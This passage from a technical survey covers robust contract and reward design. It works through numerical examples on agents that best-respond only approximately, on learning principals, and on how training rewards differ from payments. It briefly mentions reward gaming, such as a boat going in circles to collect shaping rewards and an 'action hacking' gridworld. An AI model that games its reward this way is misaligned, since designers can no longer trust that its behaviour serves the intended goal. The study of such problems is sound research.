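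They tested the search in three small navigation problems, with ε = 0.1, λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. In the cliff problem, the designer forbids moves to the edge. In the "action hacking" problem, three goals give rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the largest reward. In the last problem, the agent prefers to walk on grass that the designer wants to protect. The table gives the surrogate's objective, for which lower is better. For each acceptable policy, the greedy method finds the action whose long-run value is furthest below that of the best action, then chooses the policy for which this gap is smallest.

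| Problem | Forcing the best acceptable policy | Greedy method | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff problem, the local search keeps its starting policy, which takes a longer path to the goal, while the greedy method has the agent step back and forth near the start. In the action-hacking problem, the search leads the agent to the goal with a reward of 5, because steering it to the goal with a reward of 10 would require much larger changes to the rewards. The search can beat simple alternatives, but the experiments did not compute the optimum, so they don't show how close the search comes to it. The search also needs a complete table of states and actions, which nobody could write down for a language model.

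### Rewards from a limited budget

Wu and colleagues study a designer who can only add rewards, up to a fixed total. Their main application is computer security, where a defender places decoys in a network to lure an attacker away from real targets. The defender gains when the attacker reaches a decoy.

In one of their examples, the agent can walk to a goal worth 3, or take another route that passes a decoy and ends at a goal worth 2. With a budget of exactly 1, the designer can at best create a tie between the two routes. The designer then gets 1 if the agent breaks the tie in the designer's favour and 0 otherwise. If the agent has a tolerance of 0.02, the designer needs a budget of at least 1.02 to guarantee a payoff of 1. Just below that budget, the guaranteed payoff drops to 0. The principal in a contract problem never faces such a jump, because it can always pay a little more.

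Wu and colleagues look for allocations of added rewards that keep the intended policy optimal after any sufficiently small change to those rewards. They call these allocations interior points. They prove that an optimal interior point exists exactly when the designer can get its best payoff against a cooperative agent without spending the whole budget. An optimal interior point gives the designer this full payoff however the agent breaks ties, and even if the agent slightly misperceives the added rewards.

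It also limits the loss if the agent partly randomises. In one version of their model, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight t. The designer then gets at least a fraction

1 − 2t · ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))

of its best payoff, where γ is the discount factor and b is the agent's loss from choosing its next-best deterministic policy. With four actions, γ = 0.9, b = 1 and t = 0.01, the guarantee is 72 per cent. They prove a similar result for an agent that may choose any δ-best response.

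These guarantees assume that the designer gains only from the states where it can add rewards. If it also cares about other states, it may need slack in the agent's whole reward function, not just the added rewards. To find the allocation with the most slack, Wu and colleagues solve a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Software often solves these programs quickly, but no known method solves all of them in polynomial time. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the designer finer control, with a separate side payment for each agent, state and action, but assumes that each agent finds its optimal policy.

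### Hidden actions and payments that depend on the past

In all of these problems, the designer can tie rewards to states or actions. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024), the principal cannot see the agent's actions, as in contract theory's hidden-action problems. The agent acts for H steps and cares about its total utility. At each step, the principal sees which state the agent reaches, and the contract specifies a payment for each possible next state. Both parties know the transition probabilities, an assumption that *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) drops.

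The simplest payment rules depend only on the current state and step. Bollini and colleagues show that these can be worse than rules that also depend on the past. In their example, the agent first faces a task that costs it 1/4 and earns the principal 1. The agent then moves on to a second task, whether or not it did the first. Careful work on the second task costs 1/2 and always earns the principal 2, while careless work costs 1/8 and succeeds half the time.

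To get careful work on the second task, the principal must pay 3/4 for success. The agent is then left with 1/4 whether it works carefully or carelessly. If payments depend only on the current state, the principal must also pay 1/4 for the first task. The principal keeps 3/4 from the first task and 5/4 from the second, or 2 in total.

The principal can do better by paying nothing for the first task and offering the 3/4 only if the agent has done that task. The 1/4 the agent expects from the second task then covers the cost of the first. The principal gets 9/4, which is all the available welfare.

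This contract is fragile, though, because the agent is indifferent between doing both tasks and doing nothing, and if it does nothing, the principal gets nothing. Paying 3/4 + 2δ for success fixes this. Careless work then leaves the agent δ worse off than careful work, and doing nothing leaves it 2δ worse off, so careful work on both tasks is the only δ-best response, and the principal gets 9/4 − 2δ. A rule that depends only on the current state needs a separate margin for each task, which leaves the principal with 2 − 3δ. At δ = 0.02, the principal gets 2.21 under the first rule and 1.94 under the second.

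The advantage depends on the principal's commitment to withhold an offer if the agent skips the first task, even though that offer would still earn the principal 5/4. Bollini and colleagues point out that some other models require the contract to be optimal in every state, which rules out such threats. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) deals with a related obstacle. The follower's best response is uncertain until the leader has fixed its whole policy, so the leader cannot evaluate the early steps on their own.

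### What the intermediate states reveal

*The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies when looking at the past helps the principal. In its two-stage model, the principal sees an intermediate state but is rewarded only at the end. The principal can pay the agent for reaching certain intermediate states, or stop the project there.

If each final outcome can come from only one intermediate state, neither paying for the state nor stopping helps, since the outcome already reveals the state. If the agent has no choice in the first stage and the state depends only on chance, paying for the state doesn't help, but stopping can help a great deal. If the state reveals the agent's first action, both options can help.

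In one example, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90 per cent chance of passing a midterm presentation, after which success is certain. Without early effort, the student fails the presentation and, with no further effort, has a 10 per cent chance of success. A contract that pays 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for the final success earns the teacher 2.66 on average. If the teacher pays only for the final success, the best payment is about 2.22, and the teacher earns 2.53 on average. The teacher earns less because this payment also rewards a student who succeeds by luck after failing the presentation, which makes early effort less attractive.

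### Keeping track of the past with one number

Rules that depend only on the current state are also hard to optimise. Bollini and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find one within some constant fraction of the best, even if the agent maximises exactly. Their proof is based on vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network that together touch every link. As in the problem with forbidden actions, a payment in one state affects the agent's choices on every route that leads there.

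Letting payments depend on the whole history removes this conflict, but the contract could then need a huge number of payments. With ten states and 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences of states. Bollini and colleagues show that the principal loses nothing by replacing the history with a single number, the utility it has promised the agent from that point on. The contract then depends only on the step, the state and the promise. In the two-task example, the promise at the second task is 1/4 if the agent has done the first one and 0 if it has not.

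The algorithm rounds promises to a fine grid and works backwards from the last step. For each state and promise, it uses a linear program to choose contracts, recommended actions and promises for the next step. The contracts must approximately deliver the current promise and make the recommended actions attractive to the agent.

Because of the rounding, following the recommendations may give the agent up to ε less than deviating would, after any history. If the agent follows them, the principal gets at least OPT. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε, but with H = 10, payments of at most 1 per step and ε = 0.0001, the grid has 40 million levels.

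### Repairing the contract

An agent that maximises exactly may ignore these recommendations. Bollini and colleagues solve this by applying the sharing step from the one-step problem to every contract, with a share of √ε.

The one-step proof also applies to the agent's behaviour over all H steps. The principal again loses at most √ε from the agent's choice, but it now shares a fraction √ε of a total of up to H, so it loses at most (H + 1)√ε from the repair. With H = 10 and ε = 0.0001, that is 0.11 out of a possible 10.

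The factor H appears because the principal gives up a share of its utility at every step, while ε limits the agent's total loss over all remaining steps. A smaller share is therefore better. If the principal shares a fraction τ, it loses at most τH + ε/τ. Choosing τ = √(ε/H) reduces this bound to 2√(εH), or 0.063 in the same example.

Bollini and colleagues state their guarantee for an agent that maximises its utility exactly after the repair, however it breaks ties. The same argument covers an agent whose total utility may fall short of the maximum by up to δ. This shortfall adds to ε, so with the best choice of τ the principal's loss is at most 2√((ε + δ)H). The principal can make ε as small as it likes by computing for longer, so the bound approaches 2√(δH). If the agent may instead lose δ at every step, its total shortfall can reach Hδ and the bound becomes 2H√δ. As a fraction of the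 largest possible reward, H, this is 2√δ, about the same as in the one-step problem.

So a principal that can make payments depend on the past can find a contract with a reasonable worst-case guarantee in polynomial time, though not necessarily the best robust contract. This guarantee doesn't help a designer who needs to rule out particular actions, because sharing limits only the principal's average loss, and a harmful action taken only in a rarely visited state may lower the principal's average payoff very little. To exclude that action, the designer still needs a margin that grows as the state becomes rarer.

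## What changes when the agent or the principal has to learn?

So far, the principal has taken the tolerance δ as given. If the agent learns by trial and error, δ depends on how well it learns. If the principal has to learn, the hard part becomes finding out enough about the agent rather than computing the best contract.

### From regret to tolerance

Suppose the principal and the agent interact for T rounds. The agent's regret is the amount it lost compared with the single action that would have been best over all the rounds:

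regret = max over a′ of ( sum over t of [ u^A(p_t, a′) − u^A(p_t, a_t) ] )

Here p_t is the contract in round t and a_t is the agent's action. Let Reg(T) be an upper bound on the agent's expected regret. A learning algorithm is "no-regret" if Reg(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Several standard algorithms achieve this even if the agent sees only the rewards of the actions it took.

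Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, connect regret to approximate best responses. If the principal offers the same contract p in every round, the order of the rounds doesn't matter, only the share of them in which the agent takes each action. Dividing the regret by T then shows that the agent's average shortfall under p is at most

δ = Reg(T)/T

The T rounds are therefore equivalent to a single round in which the agent picks its action at random, with an average shortfall of at most δ. Lin and Chen conclude that the principal can secure an average utility of at least

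U* − O(√(Reg(T)/T))

where U* is its optimum against exact best responses (OPT in the contract problem) and O(x) stands for at most a constant times x. The principal needs to know the regret bound but not the agent's algorithm.

With n actions, the best algorithms have a regret of order √(nT). Ignoring constants, an agent with three actions needs about 7,500 rounds to bring δ down to 0.02. The average regret shrinks like 1/√T and the bound on the principal's loss like the square root of that, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many rounds. (Whether the training of an AI system resembles no-regret learning is a separate question.)

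The principal cannot avoid the worst case by varying the contract over time. For any plan the principal follows, Lin and Chen construct a no-regret agent that limits the principal to its worst-case utility at half the tolerance, Reg(T)/(2T). This agent plays the most harmful response its regret allows while the principal follows the plan, and switches to an ordinary learning algorithm if the principal departs from it.

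### Average and per-action shortfalls

A robust contract is designed for an agent whose every action has a shortfall below δ, but a regret bound limits only the average shortfall. An agent with an average shortfall of δ may take an action with a shortfall of √δ in up to a fraction √δ of the rounds. With δ = 0.0001, for example, it can take an action that is 0.01 worse than the best in one round out of a hundred. If the principal loses its whole utility, which is at most 1, in those rounds, its average loss is up to √δ.

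The three-action example shows how much this matters. Suppose the principal pays α = 0.5 + x for a success. High effort is then the agent's best action, and medium effort has a shortfall of 0.4x. With an average shortfall of δ, the agent can choose medium effort in a fraction δ/(0.4x) of the rounds, which lowers the average chance of success from 0.9 to 0.9 − δ/x. The principal gets

(0.5 − x)(0.9 − δ/x)

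A larger x makes medium effort rarer but raises the payment per success. The best choice is x = √(δ/1.8), which leaves the principal with 0.45 + δ − 2√(0.45δ). At δ = 0.02, the principal pays 0.605 per success and is left with 0.280.

| Tolerance δ | Principal's best worst case if every action falls short by less than δ | Principal's best worst case if only the average shortfall is at most δ |
|---|---|---|
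| 0.02 | 0.405 | 0.280 |
| 0.001 | 0.448 | 0.409 |
| 0.0001 | 0.4498 | 0.437 |

In the last row, the principal loses about 0.0002 under the per-action bound and 0.013 under the average bound, roughly sixty times as much. The principal can rule out medium effort completely with a per-action bound, but can only make medium effort rarer with an average bound, so the square root remains in the average case even in this tiny problem.

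The polynomial-time algorithm for robust contracts relies on the per-action bound. For δ = 0.02, it finds the contract α = 0.55, under which medium effort has a shortfall of exactly 0.02. An agent allowed an average shortfall of 0.02 can therefore choose medium effort every time, which leaves the principal with 0.225. The proof for the sharing contract uses only expected utilities, so its guarantee also holds when the agent chooses randomly. That contract guarantees the principal 0.265, which is more than 0.225 and close to the best possible 0.280.

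Lin and Chen's bound for contracts is much weaker here. It subtracts 4√(δ/G), where G is the margin by which the principal can make any action the agent's favourite, taken at its smallest across actions. In the example, G is about 0.067, so the bound subtracts more than 2 from a utility of 0.45. Their theorem also covers persuasion and Stackelberg games, where the leader can't hand over a share of its profit.

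For a learner, though, usually only the average bound is available, because it has to try actions to find out what they earn and will sometimes take bad ones. The same is true of quantal response, in which the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × utility), so it sometimes takes even the worst one. Lin and Chen show that with n actions and utilities between 0 and 1, this agent's average shortfall is at most (1 + ln(nλ))/λ, or about 0.017 when n = 3 and λ = 500.

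### Swap regret

The link between regret and δ no longer holds if the principal changes the contract over time. A learner can then have no regret and still respond badly to the contracts it faces, and the principal can profit from this.

Many no-regret algorithms, including the widely used multiplicative-weights method, are "mean-based". They keep a running total of what each action would have earned and rarely take an action whose total is well below the highest. Suppose an agent using such an algorithm faces the three-action problem for 1,000 rounds and chooses each action before it learns the current contract, as in Lin and Chen's model. The principal pays 0.5 for a success (or slightly more, to break the tie) in the first 400 rounds and nothing after that.

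In the first 400 rounds the agent exerts high effort, earning 60 in total while the principal gets 180. When the payments stop, high effort quickly falls behind medium effort, because it costs 0.3 a round and medium effort costs only 0.1. Medium effort has a lead of 60 over idling, which takes 600 rounds to use up, so the agent works unpaid until the end and the principal gets another 300. The principal averages 0.48 per round, more than the 0.45 it can get from an exact best responder.

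The agent ends with a total of zero. It would also have earned zero by idling throughout or by choosing medium effort throughout, and it would have earned −120 by choosing high effort throughout, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 60 more if it had idled whenever it chose medium effort.

Swap regret counts this kind of mistake. It compares the agent's earnings with those it would have had under the best rule d for replacing each action with another:

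swap regret = max over d of ( sum over t of [ u^A(p_t, d(a_t)) − u^A(p_t, a_t) ] )

In the example, the best rule replaces medium effort with idling and leaves the other actions alone, so the swap regret is 60, or 0.06 per round. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with a single fixed action. Swap regret is therefore at least as large, and an algorithm that keeps swap regret low also keeps ordinary regret low.

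Lin and Chen prove that low swap regret limits how much the principal can exploit the agent. If the agent's swap regret is at most SReg(T), the principal cannot average more than U* + O(SReg(T)/T), even if it knows the agent's algorithm and changes its strategy in every round. The proof groups the rounds by the agent's action. Within each group, that action must be nearly optimal against the average contract, because otherwise the agent would have high swap regret. All the rounds together are then again equivalent to one round with a nearly optimal agent, so the principal can gain no more than it would if such an agent made the mistakes that favour the principal most.

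This possible gain is proportional to δ, unlike the principal's possible loss. With an average swap regret of 0.02, the principal in the three-action example can secure a payoff of 0.280 and cannot get more than 0.495, which are 0.17 below OPT and 0.045 above it. The cap can fail when the agent has private information, such as costs that the principal doesn't know. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions and Stackelberg games in which the principal does much better than U* against such agents, even though they have low swap regret.

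### Learned contracts and nudging

In practice a principal often has to estimate what the agent will do. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to make these estimates in tasks with many steps. At each step the principal offers a contract, the agent sees it and acts, and the payment depends on the outcome.

They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal's contract in every state is the best one from that state on. This rules out threats like the one in the two-task example. Their method alternates between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and finding the best contracts for that policy. Each alternation settles one more step, starting from the last, so a task with H steps takes at most H + 1 alternations. Without a fixed last step, the method can cycle forever. In one example, the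 principal starts paying for an effort that moves the agent out of a certain state. The agent then expects payments whenever it is in that state, so it prefers to stay there. The principal withdraws the offer, and the cycle begins again.

The usual linear program for the cheapest payments tends to leave the agent indifferent between two actions, so a tiny error in the principal's estimates can change the agent's choice. This makes the principal's utility discontinuous in those estimates. In the three-action example, if high effort costs the agent 0.301 instead of 0.3, the agent prefers medium effort at α = 0.5, and the principal gets 0.25 instead of 0.45. Raising α to 0.5025 would have prevented this.

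Ivanov and colleagues deal with this by "nudging", which adds a strict margin ξ to the constraints in the linear program:

estimated value of the intended action ≥ estimated value of any other action + ξ

If each estimate may be off by up to e, the principal needs ξ = 2e, because it may have overrated the intended action by e and underrated another by e. An agent that best-responds exactly will then do as intended. In the one-step problem, this means every other action must have a shortfall of at least 2e, which is sometimes stricter than necessary.

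The extra payment at each step is at most 2e/d, where d measures how well a single outcome identifies the intended action. It is the probability of the most identifying outcome under that action, minus the same outcome's highest probability under any other action. For high effort in the three-action example, d is 0.4, so each unit of margin costs at most 2.5, slightly more than the exact figure of 2.25. Some actions have no outcome that is likelier under them than under every other action. An action whose outcome probabilities are the average of two other actions' is one example, and the principal may be unable to give it any margin. This can happen even when there are at least as many outcomes as actions, although Ivanov and colleagues state that every action then has an identifying outcome.

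Errors also build up over time, because the value of an early action depends on the estimates for all later steps. With ten steps, an error of 0.001 per step and d = 0.8, the bound on the total cost of nudging is about 0.14. This bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

### Experiments with learned contracts

Ivanov and colleagues first tested their method without nudging, on projects with ten stages and 1,023 possible states. In each state the agent could take a free action or a costly one that raised the probability of the outcome the principal wanted from 0.1 to 0.9. They drew the costs and rewards at random. They trained five times on each of three such projects, then tested the learned contracts on an agent that best-responds exactly.

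The principal came within about two per cent of its optimum, although it chose the right action to encourage in only about 90 per cent of the states. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that most of the mistakes were in states that the agent rarely visits or where the two actions are worth about the same. The discontinuity is therefore a worst case, and random errors do not necessarily trigger it. But the agent made no errors in this test, so the result covers only the principal's mistakes.

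The larger experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Both would do better if each left the other's coins alone, but players that learn independently fail to cooperate. The principal recommends a move to each player and pays those that follow the recommendation. It aims to maximise the players' total reward while keeping payments low, and tries to set the payments so that following is best for each player whatever the other does.

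On a 7 × 7 grid with 50 steps, Ivanov and colleagues trained the principal and then trained new players from scratch to respond to it. The new players followed the recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states, and their total reward nearly matched that of fully cooperative players. The payments came to just over 30 per cent of that total. A simple rule that spent the same amount by giving each player a fixed proportion of the total reward produced a much worse result.

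On a smaller 3 × 3 grid with 20 steps, the method failed at first. The learned contracts looked nearly optimal during training, but the new players fell short of the cooperative total and did no better than under the simple rule. Each player had found a policy that earned it 5 to 10 per cent more than the recommended one, given how the other actually played. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the failure to a simplifying assumption in training, that the other player either always follows the recommendations or always ignores them.

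The researchers fixed the problem by nudging, which meant raising the payments by 10 per cent of the players' total reward. The new players then matched the cooperative total and followed about 90 per cent of the recommendations, up from 80. The simple rule still fell short after the same increase. The researchers saw the need for nudging only when they trained new players against the finished contracts.

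### A principal that starts with no information

The principal in these experiments had access to the agent's estimated values during training. Bacchiocchi and colleagues study a principal that knows neither the agent's costs c nor the outcome probabilities F. In each of T rounds, the principal offers a contract with payments between 0 and 1 and sees only the outcome. The agent's type is drawn each round from a fixed distribution that the principal doesn't know. The agent always takes the δ-best response that is worst for the principal.

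Their algorithm has two parts:

1. Divide the range of each payment into steps of size ε = T^(−1/(m+1)), where m is the number of outcomes. This gives a grid of roughly (1/ε)^m contracts.
2. Treat each contract as one arm of a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payouts. The algorithm for this part, UCB1, always picks the contract with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the principal tries it more often.

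The principal doesn't need to know δ or its own rewards in advance, because the algorithm learns from the results of each contract, which reflect the agent's tolerance. If the agent may take any δ-best response, not always the worst, the principal can replace UCB1 with a bandit algorithm that makes no assumption about how the payouts arise.

The grid contains a nearly optimal contract, even though a small change in payments can change the agent's action. Lowering each payment by less than ε changes the agent's utility from any action by less than ε, so it has the same effect as adding at most ε to the agent's tolerance. Sharing a fraction √ε of the profit with the agent limits how much the principal can lose from this. Some contract on the grid therefore earns within about 2√ε of the best contract's profit, and over T rounds the principal loses about T√ε by using the grid.

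The search for the best of K contracts costs about √(KT), where K is (1/ε)^m. A finer grid lowers the first cost and raises the second. With the chosen ε the two are equal, and the principal's total regret compared with always offering the best robust contract is of order

T^(1 − 1/(2(m+1)))

up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round does go to zero, but very slowly when there are many outcomes. With ten outcomes it falls like T^(−1/22), so it takes about 10^22 rounds to reach 0.1. The grid then has steps of 0.01 and about 10^20 contracts. At a million rounds per second, this would take over 300 million years.

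A better algorithm could help only to a limited extent. Bacchiocchi and colleagues note that a lower bound of order T^(1 − 1/(m+2)), which Zhu and colleagues proved for agents that best-respond exactly, also applies to robust contracts. The bound holds even if the agent's type never changes.

| Outcomes | Rounds for an average regret of 0.1 with this algorithm | Rounds that any algorithm needs in the worst case |
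|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| 5 | 10^12 | 10^7 |
| 10 | 10^22 | 10^12 |
| 20 | 10^42 | 10^22 |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so only their rough size matters. The last two columns both grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, though nobody has closed the gap between them. Learning an optimal contract can therefore be practically impossible even when computing it is easy. With 60 actions and 20 outcomes, a principal that knows F and c can find the best robust contract by solving 1,830 linear programs with about twenty unknowns each.

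### Seeing the agent's actions afterwards

Much of this difficulty comes from how little the principal observes. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the principal knows the agent's type and observes the agent's action after each round, although payments can still depend only on the outcome.

The principal can then estimate the outcome probabilities of each action separately and search for the payments at which the agent switches from one action to another. Its regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3) if it doesn't know the agent's costs and √T if it does. The √T rate also holds, under further technical assumptions, if the agent plans ahead over many steps. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds if the costs are unknown and 100 if they are known, whatever the number of outcomes.

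The constants can be large, especially in problems with many steps, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can be efficient in both the number of rounds and computing time. They also assume that the agent best-responds exactly. The search for switching points depends on this assumption, because an agent with tolerance δ may switch anywhere within a range of payments.

### An agent with a mistaken model

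An agent may also fail to best-respond because it is wrong about the world. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, the agent plans perfectly but with the wrong transition probabilities, while the principal knows the true ones. To get a particular action, the principal solves the usual linear program, minimising the expected payment under the true probabilities, but the constraints use the agent's probabilities.

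An agent's mistaken belief about how often an action succeeds can hurt or help the principal. Suppose the agent in the three-action example believes that high effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time instead of 90. To get high effort, the principal would have to pay 0.667 on success, which would leave the principal with 0.3, so it settles for medium effort and gets 0.4. If the agent instead believes that high effort always succeeds, a payment of 0.4 on success is enough, and the principal gets 0.54. The agent then expects to earn 0.1 but earns 0.06, less than the 0.1 it would have earned from medium effort.

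The paper's simulations show the same effect in random problems with five states, three actions and three steps, with results averaged over 20 trials. The principal promised larger payments to agents with mistaken beliefs than to agents with correct ones, but it paid out less and did better overall. This makes sense because the cheapest way to motivate a mistaken agent is to promise large payments for outcomes whose probability it overestimates.

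To exploit or correct for the agent's beliefs, the principal has to know them. In the paper's learning method, the principal starts with about 300 models the agent might believe and treats them as equally likely. Before each episode, it picks one at random according to the current probabilities and computes the best contract for that model. Afterwards it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. Only the agent's actions are informative, because the states that follow depend on the true transition probabilities and not on what the agent believes.

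After 200 episodes of three steps each, the principal had identified the agent's model. With one step per episode, it sometimes failed because the agent seldom or never reached some combinations of states and actions. It also wasn't guaranteed to succeed if the correct model was missing from the list. Small errors in the estimated probabilities could be very harmful, while some larger ones did little harm. The method assumes that the principal knows the agent's costs and sees its actions, and it has no theoretical guarantee yet.

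A principal that can't learn the agent's beliefs can still protect itself if it knows how wrong they could be. Lin and Chen show, for persuasion, that an agent whose probabilities are off by at most ε always takes an action whose expected payoff is within 2ε of the best available. The same argument works for contracts with payments of at most 1. Because the bound holds for every action the agent might take, the principal can use an ordinary robust contract. If the agent's estimated chances of success may each be off by 0.1, the principal needs a contract that allows for a shortfall of δ = 0.2, and can guarantee itself 0.222. If it knew that the agent underestimates high effort's chance of success by exactly 0.1, it could guarantee itself 0.4.

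## Which assumptions of the contract model hold for a training reward?

Under a contract, a principal pays an agent that finds the work costly, whereas a training reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network. Some terms of the contract model have close counterparts in training, and others have loose ones or none.

| Term in the contract model | Closest counterpart in training | Fit |
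|---|---|---|
| Payments | Numerical rewards | Poor: they cost the designer nothing |
| Agent's costs | Penalties in the training objective | Partial: the designer chooses them |
| Outcomes | Whatever the scoring covers, such as a text or a test result | Good |
| Hidden action | Qualities of a response that the scoring misses | Partial: the response itself is visible |
| Opting out | Declining to answer, or staying at the original model | Partial: the system cannot refuse training |
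| Limited liability | None, since rewards can be negative | None |
| Known F and c | Samples of the system's current behaviour | Poor |
| Listed action set | Every policy the network can represent | Poor |

The assumption that the principal must pay the agent matters most, because these payments cause both the principal's loss from making the contract robust and the difficulty of computing a robust contract.

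### Rewards that cost nothing

Suppose that in the three-action example the designer rewards success with a number k, which costs the designer nothing. The agent's costs are still 0.1 for medium effort and 0.3 for high effort, and the designer's utility is now the chance of success.

High effort gives the agent 0.4k − 0.2 more than medium effort, and this gap grows without limit as k increases. At δ = 0.02 the designer needs k = 0.55, the same value as in the contract. At δ = 10 it needs k = 25.5. The designer gets 0.9 in both cases, so it can scale up the reward to overcome any fixed tolerance without reducing its own payoff.

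A free reward also simplifies the computation. If each unit of pay costs the principal κ units, the algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues can rank actions by F_a · r − κc_a. When the reward is free, κ = 0, so the ranking depends only on F_a · r, the action's expected value to the designer. If the designer can measure r, they don't need a linear program, because a large enough multiple of r excludes every action worse than the best one from the agent's approximate best responses.

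Scaling works only if the tolerance stays put while the reward grows. If the agent instead tolerates a fixed fraction of the best return, the relevant figure for medium effort is

(0.4k − 0.2)/(0.9k − 0.3)

The shortfall from medium effort is 33 per cent of the best return at k = 1 and 43.7 per cent at k = 10, and it never exceeds 0.4/0.9, or about 44 per cent. An agent that tolerates a loss of half may therefore choose medium effort at any scale. Adding a penalty for failure only moves the zero point, so the same limit applies once the shortfall is measured against the range between the best and worst actions. With a reward of 1 for success and −5 for failure, high effort earns 0.1 and medium effort −2.1. The shortfall is 22 times the best return, but 43 per cent of that range.

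Which kind of tolerance is more realistic depends on the training method. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt and usually divides the difference by the spread of those rewards. Doubling every reward then changes nothing, even if the objective contains a separate penalty for drifting from the original model. If the method doesn't divide by the spread, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving that penalty.

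### Costs and caps

The designer does face some limits. Admissible policy teaching penalized the designer for the size of the change to an existing reward. Usually, though, the designer's burden is the work of labelling responses or building tests. That work depends on how many responses people examine, not on how large a number they attach to each, so it doesn't stop the designer from scaling up the reward.

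Payments are a real expense in some models where learning systems trade with each other. In Helou's *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the principal might be an insurer that offers discounts, which reduce its own reward. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis had to add the other contract assumptions explicitly in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2026). They give agents a fixed cost for acting and an extra action that rejects the contract, and they allow only non-negative shares of the reward. They also make the principal learn much more slowly than the agents, because otherwise it would cut the agents' share to zero before they learned to reject bad offers.

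In ordinary training, the best candidate for the agent's cost is the penalty for drift. Wang and colleagues model the trained system as maximising

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

KL divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If each policy counts as an action, the training objective has the same form as F_a · p − c_a. In the political example, where β = 1, the penalty is 0.07 for raising the probability of a neutral answer from 10 to 23 per cent, and 1.00 for raising it to 69 per cent. Staying at the original model incurs no penalty, so it resembles opting out, but it already gives the user an average utility of 1.1.

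Wang and colleagues cap rewards at a level B and prove that the best capped reward gives B to every response worth more to the user than some threshold and 0 to every response worth less. This threshold equals the average utility that the resulting model delivers. In the political example, where the cap is 3, the average of 1.69 lies between the two answers' values of 1 and 2, so their rewards are 0 and 3.

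In practice they smooth the threshold, because a tiny error near it would otherwise flip a response's reward. The smoothed version achieved the highest average reward in all four test settings. GPT-4 rated its responses better than or tied with those of the alternatives about two thirds of the time.

Even if the designer loses nothing by giving reward, a cap on the reward makes the agent's tolerance matter again. In the three-action example, a reward between 0 and 1 can make high effort better for the agent than medium effort by at most 0.2. If the designer can also penalise failure by up to 1, which limited liability would forbid, this gap can rise to 0.6.

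| Tolerance δ | Best robust contract | Free reward from 0 to 1 | Free reward from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

### Widening the margin under a cap

When the agent acts over many steps, the designer can also choose where to place the rewards. The classic method is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and adds

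γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. A boat could gain no advantage from these extra rewards by going in circles.

Every shortfall stays the same too, as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out, so this method leaves the margin unchanged and cannot push a bad action outside a fixed tolerance. It can change the speed of learning, however, and so may lower δ. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of each action's value. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that even adding a constant to Φ, which leaves the preferences unchanged, can make shaping more effective.

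To widen the margin, the designer must change the rewards in a way that does not cancel. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) start from a target policy and use a linear program to maximise the action gap, the amount by which the target action's long-run value exceeds that of the next-best action. They restrict rewards to between −1 and 1 because the gap could otherwise grow without limit. One of their tests uses a 60-state corridor with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95.

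| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0485 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0509 |

All three rewards make walking to the goal the best policy. But an agent that ignores differences of 0.01 will reliably walk there only if each step is penalized. The learning experiments are consistent with this: agents learned the policy faster with either penalty-based reward than with the goal reward alone.

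Adding rewards did not always help. A constant bonus at every third state slowed learning, whereas bonuses that rose towards the goal sped it up. A reward on every state, chosen to have a gap near zero, did much worse than one the linear program designed. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also works within a cap, but revises the rewards as the learner's policy changes.

The linear program requires the designer to know the right action in every state. A designer who knows this could often train the system to imitate the target policy directly. Reinforcement learning is most useful when the designer can judge results but cannot say in advance what the system should do. In that case, the judgements may be wrong.

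### An inexact agent and an incorrect reward

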